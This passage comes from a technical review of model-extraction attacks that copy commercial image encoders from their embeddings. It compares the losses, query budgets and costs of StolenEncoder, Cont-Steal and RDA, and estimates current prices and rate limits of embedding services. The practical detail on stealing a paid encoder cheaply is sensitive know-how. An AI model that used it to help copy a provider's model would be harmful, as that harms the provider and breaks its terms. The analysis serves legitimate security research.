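Sha and colleagues attribute the advantage to the richer information in embeddings. That alone doesn't explain why the gap in agreement grew from 0.073 to 0.315 when the queries changed to house numbers. The likely reason is that a CIFAR-10 classifier has to assign every house number to one of its ten classes, such as aeroplane or frog. The label then depends on class boundaries that have nothing to do with digits, and some classes may hardly come up at all. The attacker learns very little from such labels about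 how the target distinguishes cats from dogs. But the embedding of a house number still records the encoder's response to edges, colours and shapes, many of which also occur in photographs of animals. When the queries are CIFAR-10 images, the labels cover all ten classes and are mostly correct, so the attacker has something close to an ordinary labelled training set and the embeddings add less.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. A stolen encoder gets a new linear layer trained on labelled images before the test, while a stolen classifier already has a last layer. If Sha and colleagues tested the classifier without further training, the surrogate that learned from labels of house numbers was never trained on a labelled CIFAR-10 image.

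In an experiment by Dziedzic and colleagues, retraining the last layer of a copy made from labels closed only a small part of its accuracy gap with a copy made from embeddings. On CIFAR-10, retraining raised the label-trained copy's accuracy from 65.6% to 66.9%, while the copy made from embeddings reached 75.5%. On SVHN, the label-trained copy reached 38.1% even after retraining, against 69.6% for the one made from embeddings. A new layer could matter more when the queries look nothing like the downstream task.

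### Whether a longer vector reveals more

Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that encoders are easier to steal because their outputs have so many dimensions. The comparison with labels is consistent with this idea but can't establish it, because an embedding is not only longer than a label but also comes from before the layer that discards most of the information. Length alone also can't be what matters, because returning each of an embedding's 512 numbers twice would double its length without giving the attacker any new information.

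A fair test keeps the encoder fixed and changes how many numbers the attacker gets. Liu and colleagues came close to this when they tested a defence that keeps only the $k$ largest values of a 512-number embedding and sets the rest to zero. When they attacked an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy on traffic signs was 79.43% with all 512 values, 78.66% with 100, 74.48% with 50 and 61.39% with 10. For an encoder trained on STL10, the surrogate did no worse with 100 values (74.87%) than with all of them (74.57%).

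The provider could therefore withhold four-fifths of the numbers with almost no effect on the theft. This result slightly understates the value of a long vector, since the attacker still sees which 100 of the 512 positions were kept, and that choice alone can carry about 360 bits. Many of the withheld values were also probably close to zero. Customers didn't need all the values either, since the accuracy of the STL10 target stayed at 74.97% when only 200 of the 512 were kept.

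Comparisons between different encoders give conflicting evidence on the dimension hypothesis. In the attacks by Liu and colleagues, surrogates of an ImageNet encoder with 2,048 outputs reached 98% to 108% of the target's accuracy, depending on the task, while surrogates of CLIP's image encoder, with 1,024 outputs, reached 93% to 101%. This supports the hypothesis. But Dziedzic and colleagues came within 2.1 points of an encoder with 512 outputs on CIFAR-10 after 9,000 queries, and were still 10.3 points behind one with 2,048 outputs after 250,000. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, because the encoders also differ in architecture, training data and quality. In the second comparison, the encoder with 2,048 outputs was much better than the other, so there was more to copy.

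There is strong evidence that embeddings reveal more than labels, but only weak evidence that longer embeddings reveal more than shorter ones. A cleaner experiment should now be easy to run. Cohere, which sells language and embedding models, offers vectors from its embed-v5.0-pro model at six lengths, from 256 to 2,048 numbers. It trains the model to put coarse information first in the vector and finer detail later. An attacker could request embeddings of the same images at each length, train a surrogate on each set, and compare the results. The reseller Vercel claims that customers can cut the vectors of an older Cohere model from 1,536 numbers to 256 with "limited quality loss". If that is right, a thief probably wouldn't lose much by using the shorter vectors.

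### Access to the projection head

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested an attacker with more than black-box access, who could use the target's projection head or at least see its output. Developers usually discard this head after training. Access to it seems valuable because the training loss acts on the head's output and only indirectly on the embedding.

They stole an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 using 9,000 queries from the CIFAR-10 test set. In their main comparison, the surrogate trained on plain embeddings reached 76.9% on CIFAR-10 and 67.3% on SVHN, while the one trained on the head's output reached 75.6% and 69.8%. Access to the head's output didn't help overall, but it seemed to help on SVHN.

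That apparent benefit disappears on closer inspection. The surrogate trained on embeddings used the soft nearest neighbours loss, while the one trained on the head's output used InfoNCE, the type of contrastive loss used in SimCLR. Dziedzic and colleagues also report a surrogate trained on embeddings with InfoNCE, which allows a like-for-like comparison.

| What the attacker uses | Loss function | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
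|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Soft nearest neighbours | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Embeddings | InfoNCE | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Output of the head | InfoNCE | 75.6% | 65.0% | 69.8% |

With the same loss function, access to the head adds between 0.1 and 0.4 points, which could easily be noise. The better result on SVHN comes from the loss function.

This makes sense, because the head computes its output from the embedding and drops information, as the rotation test by Chen and colleagues showed. An attacker without the target's head can train a substitute from the embeddings, but this did worse, reaching 59.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the main comparison. A provider that sells the embeddings gains little protection from keeping the head secret.

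### Image-embedding services in 2025 and 2026

Clarifai's paid service charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries when Liu and colleagues attacked it in 2022. Its architecture, pre-training dataset and input size were not public. Services now on sale mostly fit the assumptions of the 2022 papers, and in some respects they are more favorable to an attacker than those papers assumed.

Cohere lets customers choose the length of the vector and whether its numbers are floating-point, 8-bit integers or single bits. They can request several formats in one call. AWS sells the older Cohere Embed v4 through Bedrock with up to 1,536 numbers, in floating-point format by default. Amazon's and Google's own models go up to 3,072. A customer might choose a shorter or coarser vector to save storage, but an attacker can request the longest and most precise one.

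But the precision is probably lower than 32 bits. The sample answer in Cohere's *Unlocking the Power of Multimodal Embeddings* begins with −0.025604248 and 0.0154418945. Both match 16-bit floating-point values to every digit shown, which would be very unlikely if the service returned full 32-bit precision. At 16 bits, a 2,048-number embedding can hold at most 32,768 bits, rather than 65,536. The difference hardly matters to someone training a surrogate, but it does matter for methods that need very exact outputs. Jagielski and colleagues needed 64-bit precision to recover small networks, and an attacker who estimates gradients by changing single pixels may find that the changes are too small to alter the 16-bit outputs.

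The attacker also has slightly less control over the input than the definition suggests. Cohere enlarges images of fewer than 3,136 pixels and shrinks those of more than about 2.46 million. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so Cohere would enlarge it before encoding it. The surrogate can learn to imitate the resizing and the encoder together, but shrinking a large photograph may erase a carefully placed change to a few pixels.

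Newer services also have settings that the 2022 threat models don't include. Cohere, for example, asks customers whether an embedding is for search, classification or clustering, and an attacker has to use the same setting for every query. Its model can also combine a picture and text in one embedding, so an attacker who sends only images will copy only part of what the model does.

Image embeddings have become much cheaper since 2022. Voyage AI, another seller of embeddings, charges by the pixel, from $0.00003 to $0.0012 per image. A 224 by 224 pixel image costs about $0.00003, or three cents per thousand, roughly a hundredth of Clarifai's price in 2022. Cohere's price appears to be similar. The price aggregator CloudPrice lists Embed 5 Pro at $0.50 per million image tokens, and an AWS listing for a Cohere model gives a rate of one token per 784 pixels. If both figures apply to the same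 model, a thousand images of that size also cost about three cents.

Rate limits aren't much of an obstacle either. According to Cohere's *Different Types of API Keys and Rate Limits*, paying customers can embed 400 images a minute and ask for more. At that rate, the 5,000 queries that Liu and colleagues sent to Clarifai would take twelve and a half minutes, and the largest attack by Dziedzic and colleagues would take a little over ten hours. Limits would matter more for an attack that sends a newly altered version of every image on each pass. Liu and colleagues used 113,000 images and 100 passes to copy CLIP. Sending a new version of each image on every pass, on top of the originals, would have required 11.4 million queries, or about 20 days at Cohere's standard rate.

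Cohere's *Going Live* says that every user receives a free trial key on registration, which allows 5 images a minute and 1,000 calls a month. If five images can share a call, one free account could embed 5,000 images a month, as many as the Clarifai attack used. The assumption that nobody checks who is sending queries therefore looks realistic for small attacks, though paying customers have to provide billing details.

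Providers rely partly on contracts to discourage copying. ConductAtlas, an independent site that monitors companies' terms, lists a ban on developing competing models in Cohere's usage policy. Cohere's *Usage Policy* allows the company to restrict, suspend or terminate access for anyone who breaks it. Anthropic's terms for its models on Amazon's platform, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, forbid customers from using the service to build a competing product, including "to train competing AI models". These models aren't sold as embedding services, but the clause shows how such a ban can work.

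A clause like this clearly covers a thief who opens a rival embedding service. It may not cover someone who trains a surrogate privately to prepare adversarial examples, since that surrogate may never compete with any service. In either case, the provider can close the account only after noticing the copying, and by then the attacker may already have all the embeddings they need.

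## How a surrogate encoder is trained from embeddings

To copy an encoder, an attacker needs unlabelled images, an untrained network, and a loss function that measures how far the network's embeddings are from the target's. The published methods differ mainly in the loss function and in how many times the attacker queries the target with the same image.

### Copying each embedding

The simplest method treats the target's embedding as the right answer. The attacker sends each of $n$ surrogate images $x_i$ to the service once and stores the embedding $v_i = f_t(x_i)$. They then run the images through the surrogate in small batches and, after each batch, adjust its weights slightly to reduce the squared error

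$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f_s(x_i) - v_i \rVert^2$$

Sha and colleagues call this the conventional attack because attackers had already copied classifiers this way, using labels or probabilities instead of embeddings. Dziedzic and colleagues use a broader term, direct extraction, for any attack that compares the two encoders' embeddings without a projection head.

The surrogate's embeddings must have as many dimensions as the target's, a number the attacker can count in any embedding the target returns. The loss also penalises a surrogate whose embeddings are a rotated copy of the target's, so a surrogate with a low loss can replace the target in front of an existing classifier.

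The method works poorly when the attacker has few images. Liu and colleagues used 2,500 ImageNet images to steal an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The stored embeddings contained 1.28 million numbers, while the surrogate, a ResNet-34, has 21.3 million weights. A network that large can reproduce the stored embeddings without learning what embeddings the target would produce for other images. The surrogate's accuracy on traffic signs was 51.50%, compared with 80.67% for the target. An encoder trained with SimCLR on the same 2,500 images, without any queries to the target, reached 71.40%, so an attacker with so few images would have done better to train an encoder this way than to steal one.

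### Adding altered images

StolenEncoder gets more training material out of the same embeddings. On each pass through the data, the program makes a randomly altered version $\mathcal{A}(x_i)$ of every image by flipping it, changing its colours or turning it grey. The surrogate has to return the stored embedding for both versions:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ d\big(f_s(x_i), v_i\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_s(\mathcal{A}(x_i)), v_i\big) \Big]$$

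Here $d$ is the Euclidean distance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the altered images. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with $\lambda$ and then levelled off, and they chose a value of 20.

A more literal version would also send the altered image to the target and match the returned embedding. StolenEncoder avoids those queries by assuming that $f_t(\mathcal{A}(x)) \approx f_t(x)$. This is plausible for a target trained by contrastive learning, which brings altered versions of an image together. But the match can only be approximate, because that training acts on the projection head's output and only indirectly on the embedding.

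The approximation made no meaningful difference in the test. With 2,500 images, StolenEncoder reached 79.17% on traffic signs, and the version that queried every altered image reached 79.11%. This 0.06-point difference is too small to matter, since Liu and colleagues report 79.43% for StolenEncoder with the same settings in their main experiment.

The result was 79.17% with the altered images and 51.50% without them, but this gap of almost 28 points may exaggerate the value of the images themselves. Removing the second term also shrinks the total loss to roughly a twentieth of its size, and the published algorithm adjusts the weights in proportion to the loss's gradient. The version without altered images may therefore have learned more slowly, in addition to having less material to learn from.

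Later experiments suggest that most of the benefit is real. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using 2,500 images and Adam, a training procedure that largely cancels differences in the overall size of the loss. The conventional attack reached 20% of the target's accuracy on traffic signs, and StolenEncoder reached 64%. Sha and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the images used for queries. StolenEncoder raised agreement with a CIFAR-10 encoder from 0.499 to 0.766 when they queried it with STL10 photographs, but only from 0.785 to 0.811 when they used the encoder's own training images.

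### Comparing images with one another

Both of these losses consider one image at a time. Cont-Steal also uses the other images in the batch. For each image, the program makes two altered views with RandAugment, a tool that applies randomly chosen distortions. It sends one view to the target, which returns the embedding $t_i$, and the other to the surrogate, which returns $s_i$. With $N$ images in the batch, the loss for image $i$ is

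$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i, t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i, t_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i, s_k)/\tau}}$$

This loss has the same form as SimCLR's, except that half of the embeddings come from the target, which doesn't change. Training pulls $s_i$ towards the target's embedding of the same image and pushes it away from both encoders' embeddings of other images. Sha and colleagues usually use batches of 128 images, so each image has 127 negatives from the target and 127 from the surrogate. They describe the other embeddings as anchors that help to locate each image.

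Unlike squared error, this loss can be lower for a surrogate that differs from the target than for an exact copy. Suppose a batch contains only two photographs, both of dogs, and the target's embeddings of them are ten degrees apart. If we ignore the surrogate's own negatives, the loss for the first photograph depends only on how much more similar $s_1$ is to $t_1$ than to $t_2$. An exact copy gives a difference in cosine similarity of 0.015. The largest possible difference is 0.174, which occurs when $s_1$ points 85 degrees away from $t_1$, on the side opposite $t_2$. In a larger and more varied batch, the loss also penalizes similarity to embeddings that point in other directions, which keeps $s_1$ closer to $t_1$.

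Wu and colleagues had a related problem with CLIP, whose image embeddings are less evenly spread than those of an ImageNet encoder. They reasoned that pushing different images' embeddings apart strongly would spread the surrogate's embeddings too evenly, so when they copied CLIP, they gave much more weight to matching its embeddings directly.

Even so, Cont-Steal scored best when Sha and colleagues compared methods on a CIFAR-10 encoder. InfoNCE in this table is the contrastive loss that Dziedzic and colleagues used, which takes all its negatives from the target.

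| Method | Agreement, CIFAR-10 queries | Agreement, STL10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | 0.785 | 0.499 |
| StolenEncoder | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| InfoNCE | 0.826 | 0.806 |
| Cont-Steal | 0.845 | 0.829 |

Sha and colleagues' description suggests that they ran InfoNCE without altered images. If so, altered images alone (StolenEncoder) and comparisons alone (InfoNCE) each close most of the gap on STL10. Using both closes only a little more of it.

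The table also casts doubt on a more dramatic result from the same paper. Sha and colleagues tested the effect of the surrogate-side negatives, the second sum in the denominator, on an encoder trained with BYOL. With STL10 queries, agreement was 0.817 with these negatives and 0.314 without them. However, the paper describes the removed negatives inconsistently, as surrogate-side in the text but as the target's in the table's label.

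If the text is right, the reduced loss is essentially InfoNCE, which reached 0.806 in the other comparison, only 0.023 below Cont-Steal. That comparison used a different target and task, but this hardly seems enough to explain a drop to 0.314. In tests by Wu and colleagues, InfoNCE averaged 69.43% accuracy over seven tasks, and a loss modelled on Cont-Steal's, with negatives from both encoders, averaged 72.23%. The surrogate-side negatives probably add a few points, and the 0.314 looks more like the result of a failed training run.

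More negatives didn't help within Cont-Steal either. Agreement was 0.827 with batches of 16 images, 0.813 with 128 and 0.775 with 256. Smaller batches also mean more weight adjustments per pass, so these results don't show that extra negatives are harmful. But they don't support the idea that an attacker needs a great many of them.

### Which loss suits which query budget

Dziedzic and colleagues compared the widest range of losses. In one series of experiments, they copied a CIFAR-10 encoder using house-number images from SVHN and measured the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The soft nearest neighbours loss, another contrastive loss, works with distances between embeddings.

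| Queries | Squared error | InfoNCE | Soft nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.1% | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 38.6% | 40.0% |
| 5,000 | 55.6% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| 20,000 | 58.1% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| 50,000 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |

They conclude that squared error tends to work better with few queries and InfoNCE with many. This may be because squared error uses every number in each embedding, which helps when there are few embeddings, while a contrastive loss benefits from comparing a large variety of images. The soft nearest neighbours loss did fairly well throughout, so an attacker who doesn't know how many queries they will be able to make might prefer it.

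The results for a larger ImageNet encoder mostly agree. With 200,000 ImageNet queries, the surrogate reached 79.0% on CIFAR-10 with InfoNCE and 56.1% with squared error. But some squared-error results are erratic. Accuracy on STL10 was 49.5% after 50,000 queries, 27.1% after 100,000 and 47.8% after 200,000. More data shouldn't make the surrogate that much worse, so poor training settings may account for part of the gap between InfoNCE and squared error.

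The loss from Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method, works well elsewhere but produced a surrogate with only 26.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It makes the numbers in an embedding vary independently of one another, so it would penalise even a perfect copy if the target's own numbers are correlated. A contrastive loss that also uses labels reached 78.5%, but that figure may be inflated. The 9,000 labelled queries came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which has only 10,000 images. If Dziedzic and colleagues scored the surrogate on the whole test set, they had already trained it on most of those images and their labels.

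Knowledge distillation, a standard way to train a small classifier to imitate a large one, has given conflicting results. It turns both models' outputs into probabilities and compares them. Liu and colleagues got 9.54% accuracy with it and 79.43% with StolenEncoder. Sha and colleagues also found it nearly useless, with an agreement of 0.178 on STL10 queries. But in tests by Wu and colleagues, a loss of this kind averaged 70.58%, slightly better than InfoNCE.

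Scaling may be the explanation. If an embedding consists of 512 small numbers, turning them into probabilities gives values that are all close to 1/512, so the loss barely distinguishes between images. Dividing the numbers by a small temperature first would enlarge the differences. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the numbers unchanged.

### Averaging several views

RDA, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, begins with an objection to StolenEncoder. The attacker's images may be unlike those on which the provider trained the target, and the target may then return quite different embeddings for different views of one image. A single stored embedding could be a poor guide to the rest. RDA therefore crops and alters each image $V$ times, sends all the views to the target and stores only their average, called a prototype:

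$$p_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{c=1}^{V} f_t\big(x_i^{(c)}\big)$$

The default is ten views. After this, the attacker trains entirely on the stored prototypes and sends no more queries.

For squared error, there is a simple reason why an average is enough. If $t_1, \dots, t_V$ are the target's embeddings of the views and $s$ is the surrogate's embedding, then

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{c=1}^{V} \lVert s - t_c \rVert^2 = \lVert s - p \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{V}\sum_{c=1}^{V} \lVert t_c - p \rVert^2$$

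The last term doesn't depend on the surrogate, so matching $s$ to the prototype is the same task as matching it to all the views at once.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with one image cut into 50 views. The embeddings of these views are closer to the prototype than to the embedding of the original image. This is weak evidence, because the prototype is the average of those same 50 embeddings, and an average is bound to be close to the vectors that went into it.

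The team's accuracy tests are more informative. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of views up to about ten, then leveled off. The team attributes this to the small surrogate dataset, but it would also be expected from averaging alone. If the views vary independently, averaging ten of them removes 90% of the variance, and averaging a hundred removes 99%.

RDA's loss has two parts. The discriminating loss resembles Cont-Steal's, with stored prototypes in place of fresh embeddings from the target. The aligning loss matches each surrogate embedding to its own prototype:

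$$\log \lVert s - p \rVert^2 - \log c(s, p)$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because of the logarithms, a small improvement counts for more when the match is already good. Removing the logarithms cost between 0.8 and 3.9 points on four tasks.

The discriminating loss alone did better on traffic signs (65.77% against 55.96%), while the aligning loss alone did better on house numbers (76.70% against 71.15%). Together they averaged 73.28% over seven tasks. Plain cosine similarity to the prototypes averaged 72.54%, so the gain was small for the added complexity.

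RDA trains the surrogate on prototypes, each a blend of embeddings, so the surrogate learns to produce the same embedding for different crops of a picture even where the target produces different ones. This extra stability may suit a thief, but it could be a flaw for reconnaissance. RDA's tests don't settle this, because Wu and colleagues report only accuracy, not how well the surrogate agrees with the target.

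### Cosine similarity or distance

Liu and colleagues tried three measures of the mismatch $d$ in StolenEncoder. On traffic signs, Euclidean distance gave 75% to 79% accuracy, depending on the target, the sum of absolute differences gave 73% to 77%, and cosine similarity gave only 59% to 61%. They explain that cosine similarity compares only the directions of two embeddings, so a surrogate can score perfectly while returning vectors of very different lengths. Yet Cont-Steal uses cosine similarity alone and beat StolenEncoder in the comparison by Sha and colleagues.

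These findings are compatible because the two methods use cosine similarity differently. In the StolenEncoder test, it was the only measure of how well a single embedding matched. Cont-Steal uses it to rank the correct image against more than two hundred alternatives, which gives the surrogate information about how images relate to one another.

A wrong length may also have little effect on downstream classification. In the dog-and-truck example, doubling the dog's embedding from $(3, 1)$ to $(6, 2)$ raises its score from 2 to 4, and the predicted class is still "dog". The prediction stays the same for any linear classifier without constant terms, because changing only an embedding's length multiplies every class score by the same factor.

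The results of Wu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues. Wu's group also tested cosine similarity as the only measure of the match, and it did better than squared error, averaging 72.54% compared with 61.00%. The gap was wider on traffic signs, where cosine similarity reached 55.53% and squared error 32.79%.

Part of the answer may be that squared error and Euclidean distance train a network differently. Let $r$ be the distance between the surrogate's embedding and the stored one. The gradient of $r^2$ has size $2r$, so its pull on the embedding weakens as the match improves. The gradient of $r$ always has size 1. Liu and colleagues describe their measure as the standard Euclidean distance, which is $r$, while the loss that did so badly for Wu and colleagues was $r^2$. RDA's aligning loss uses a logarithm, and the gradient of $\log r^2$ has size $2/r$, so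 its pull grows as the distance shrinks.

The experiments also differed in the surrogate's architecture, the downstream classifier and the use of prototypes, any of which could have affected the ranking. Settling the question would require testing $r$, $r^2$ and cosine similarity with everything else held fixed. So far, cosine similarity has been shown to be worse only for one version of StolenEncoder.

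### Counting the queries

The number of queries depends on whether the attacker stores the target's embeddings or queries the target again on every pass over the images. The table assumes 2,500 images and 100 passes. The last column gives the surrogate's accuracy as a percentage of the target's, averaged over the seven tasks that Wu and colleagues report for a CIFAR-10 encoder.

| Method | Queries per image | Total queries | Average share of target accuracy |
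|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | 1 | 2,500 | 64.0% |
| StolenEncoder | 1 | 2,500 | 82.1% |
| StolenEncoder, also querying altered images | 101 | 252,500 | not tested |
| Cont-Steal | 100 | 250,000 | 88.5% |
| RDA, one view | 1 | 2,500 | 89.8% |
| RDA, ten views | 10 | 25,000 | 93.7% |

The figure for Cont-Steal follows from its published algorithm, which sends the target a new view of every image on each pass. Sha and colleagues seem to have assumed far fewer queries when they estimated the attack's cost, because their budget covers only 10,000. That budget would fit a version that queries the target once per image and reuses the embedding, but they don't describe such a version.

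Such a version might work almost as well. RDA with one view, which stores a single embedding per image and uses a loss partly modelled on Cont-Steal's, slightly outperformed Cont-Steal with a hundredth of the queries. Fresh queries on every pass therefore seem mostly unnecessary.

Cont-Steal still outperforms the conventional attack when both make the same number of queries. With a tenth of the available STL10 images and ten passes, it reached an agreement of 0.562, while the conventional attack reached 0.479 with all the images and 100 passes. Each attack made as many queries as there are images in the full set.

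The scores in the table depend heavily on how the experimenters tested the surrogates. For StolenEncoder on traffic signs, Wu and colleagues report 64% of the target's accuracy, while Liu and colleagues reported 98% with the same number of queries. Wu and colleagues used a smaller surrogate network and a linear downstream classifier, which is a stricter test than Liu and colleagues' classifier with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues also picked the best version of each surrogate by testing it on labelled CIFAR-10 images after every pass, which an attacker without labels couldn't do.

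An attacker with a fixed query budget gains more from querying new images than from querying extra views of the same images. When Wu and colleagues limited RDA to 2,500 queries, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.38% with 500 images and five views each, 71.44% with 1,250 images and two views each, and 76.36% with 2,500 images and one view each. StolenEncoder reached 71.98% with the same budget. With one view per image, RDA has nothing to average, so its lead must come from the loss and from the five altered views of each image that the surrogate is trained on in every pass. Those altered views take computing time but no queries.

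Using ten views of each of the same 2,500 images raised RDA's accuracy to 78.50%, but took ten times as many queries. Wu and colleagues don't report the accuracy for 25,000 different images with one view each, which would take the same number of queries. The trend at 2,500 queries suggests that this would have been more accurate, and unlabelled images are easy to collect. Averaging makes most sense for an attacker who has few suitable images but can make many queries.

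BESA, a 2025 add-on to these attacks by Ren and colleagues, allows the surrogate to start as an already trained encoder, whereas Liu and colleagues started from random weights. Starting from a trained encoder could save many queries, since SimCLR training on 2,500 images reached 71.40% on traffic signs with no queries. It would also make the results harder to interpret, because an experimenter would have to subtract what the surrogate could already do before the attack.

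## What theft achieves: performance and cost

A thief needs a surrogate that performs about as well as the target and costs less than using the service or training a new encoder. Surrogates from published attacks often come close to the target's accuracy, at least on easy tasks. It is less clear that stealing leaves the attacker better off, because researchers seldom measured what the same attacker could have achieved without it.

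### Copies of encoders from Google, OpenAI and Clarifai

Liu and colleagues attacked three encoders built by companies: a ResNet-50 that Google trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, OpenAI's CLIP image encoder, and Clarifai's paid service. They queried Google's encoder with 64,058 STL10 photographs, CLIP with 113,000 and Clarifai with 5,000. For each of four tasks, they then trained one classifier on the target's embeddings and another on the surrogate's.

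| Task | Google | Copy | CLIP | Copy | Clarifai | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.18% | 98.70% | 98.66% | 96.56% | 97.39% | 97.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.49% | 89.91% | 90.37% | 84.75% | 89.57% | 88.15% |
| SVHN | 72.73% | 78.56% | 70.87% | 71.27% | 67.21% | 68.42% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 75.29% | 76.96% | 80.46% | 74.50% | 61.00% | 58.16% |

The copies kept at least 93% of the target's accuracy in all twelve comparisons. This measure makes the attack look more successful than a comparison of error rates does. On Fashion-MNIST, the copy of CLIP kept 94% of CLIP's accuracy but misclassified 15.25% of the pictures, compared with 9.63% for CLIP. A shop that switched to the copy would have over 50% more mistakes to correct.

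Wu and colleagues used RDA to copy Google's encoder and CLIP into a smaller ResNet-18 network. The copy of Google's encoder kept between 94% and 99% of the original's accuracy on four tasks. The copy of CLIP kept 96% and 97% on two tasks but only 81% and 83% on the other two. The team calls these results comparable with the targets, which is generous for the two lowest figures. But RDA may not have copied CLIP any worse than StolenEncoder did, since its copy was smaller and was tested more strictly, with linear downstream classifiers.

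Some encoders seem harder to copy than others. Sha and colleagues tried Cont-Steal on three encoders available online: a vision transformer (ViT), CLIP, and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. All three scored about 90% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker queried them with CIFAR-10 images, the surrogates' agreement with their targets was 0.967 for ViT, 0.889 for CLIP and 0.712 for MAE. The team doesn't report these surrogates' accuracy, but the agreement figures limit it. The ViT surrogate's accuracy must be within 3.3 percentage points of its target's, and the MAE surrogate's can't be above 81.2%, which is at least 8.8 points below its target's.

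Clarifai is the only paid service among these targets. For legal reasons, Wu and colleagues tested public models from OpenMMLab and Hugging Face instead of commercial services, and assumed the attacker knew only the length of the models' embeddings. The copies reached 85% and nearly 100% of the targets' accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 108% and 91% on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes.

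### Harder downstream tasks

Dziedzic and colleagues copied a public ResNet-50 that Chen and He had trained on ImageNet with SimSiam. Their best-known result is 90.5% on Fashion-MNIST after 200,000 queries, against 91.9% for the target. Their results on other tasks in the same experiments were much less impressive. All these surrogates used the InfoNCE loss and queries from ImageNet's training images, which the target had also trained on.

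| Task | Target | 50,000 queries | 200,000 queries | 250,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| STL10 | 94.9% | 64.9% | 81.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.33% | 65.2% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| SVHN | 79.39% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.45% | 35.1% | 53.4% | 57.0% |

The surrogate that came within 1.4 points of its target on Fashion-MNIST was 18 points behind on CIFAR-100. Going from 50,000 to 250,000 queries added 1.7 points on Fashion-MNIST and almost 22 on CIFAR-100, so Fashion-MNIST results differ little between good and poor copies. The 48.3% on SVHN is odd because surrogates made with fewer queries did better. It may reflect a bad training run more than a limit of the attack.

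Wu and colleagues also ran a small test on difficult datasets but did not name the target encoder. On Tiny-ImageNet, RDA kept 95% of the target's accuracy and StolenEncoder kept 80%. The figures were 80% and 40% on Food101 (101 kinds of dish), and 57% and 45% on CUB-200-2011 (200 species of bird). The Tiny-ImageNet figures are probably too high for both attacks, since the team normally takes its surrogate images from that dataset.

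Telling apart 200 bird species or 101 dishes takes much finer distinctions than telling a shirt from a shoe, and customers have the most reason to pay for a good encoder on such tasks. The surrogates from both attacks kept far less of the target's accuracy on these two tasks than on Tiny-ImageNet. MNIST is so easy that a small network trained directly on its pixels, without an encoder, gets about 98%. A surrogate's score of 97% there is therefore weak evidence that the theft succeeded.

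### What the Clarifai theft saved

Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai $16 for the 5,000 queries they used to steal its encoder. Training and testing the four downstream classifiers through the service cost them $931.60. They conclude that an attacker can save a great deal by stealing the encoder and running the classifiers on the copy.

The larger bill, $931.61, equals one query for each of the 291,128 training and test images in the four datasets, at $3.20 per thousand. The saving therefore depends on how many images the attacker wants to process. A manufacturer with 300 labelled photographs would pay 96 cents to embed them, so stealing the encoder would cost more than it saved. Theft saves money only after 5,000 images, which a production line inspecting 1,000 parts a day would reach in a week.

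The attacker also can't be sure how well the stolen encoder performs compared with the original. Liu and colleagues know their copy is nearly as good as Clarifai's encoder because they paid for Clarifai's embeddings on all four tasks. To check this, an attacker would have to pay for embeddings on at least one labelled test set, though a few thousand images should be enough.

Voyage AI now charges three cents per thousand small images. At that price, the honest customer's bill would fall from $931.60 to $8.73 and the attacker's from $16 to 15 cents. Running a stolen encoder also costs money. Sha and colleagues put the price of renting an A100, a fast graphics processor, at $2.934 an hour, which would buy about 98,000 embeddings from Voyage AI. The copy is therefore cheaper to run only if the attacker keeps the processor busy with more than 27 images a second. A ResNet can easily go faster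 than that, so theft could still save money for someone with many millions of images, but it would save a small business almost nothing.

More ambitious attacks need more queries. This table applies both prices to the attacks on real encoders. Only the first $16 was actually paid. The query counts for RDA assume its default of ten views per image.

| Attack | Queries | Cost at $3.20 per thousand | Cost at $0.03 per thousand | Training time on one processor |
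|---|---|---|---|---|
| StolenEncoder on Clarifai | 5,000 | $16 | $0.15 | 0.1 hours |
| StolenEncoder on Google's encoder | 64,058 | $205 | $1.92 | 30.4 hours |
| StolenEncoder on CLIP | 113,000 | $362 | $3.39 | 53.9 hours |
| RDA on Google's encoder | 400,000 | $1,280 | $12 | 10.8 hours |
| RDA on CLIP | 600,000 | $1,920 | $18 | 16.2 hours |

The Clarifai surrogate took suspiciously little time to train. At the pace of the attack on Google's encoder, 5,000 images would have needed about 2.4 hours. Liu and colleagues enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels for the other two attacks but left the resizing to Clarifai in this one, so the surrogate probably trained on much smaller images. Smaller images would do no harm on MNIST or SVHN, where the originals are at most 32 pixels wide, but they could matter a lot to a customer looking for scratches or tumours that are only visible at full size.

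### Computing time

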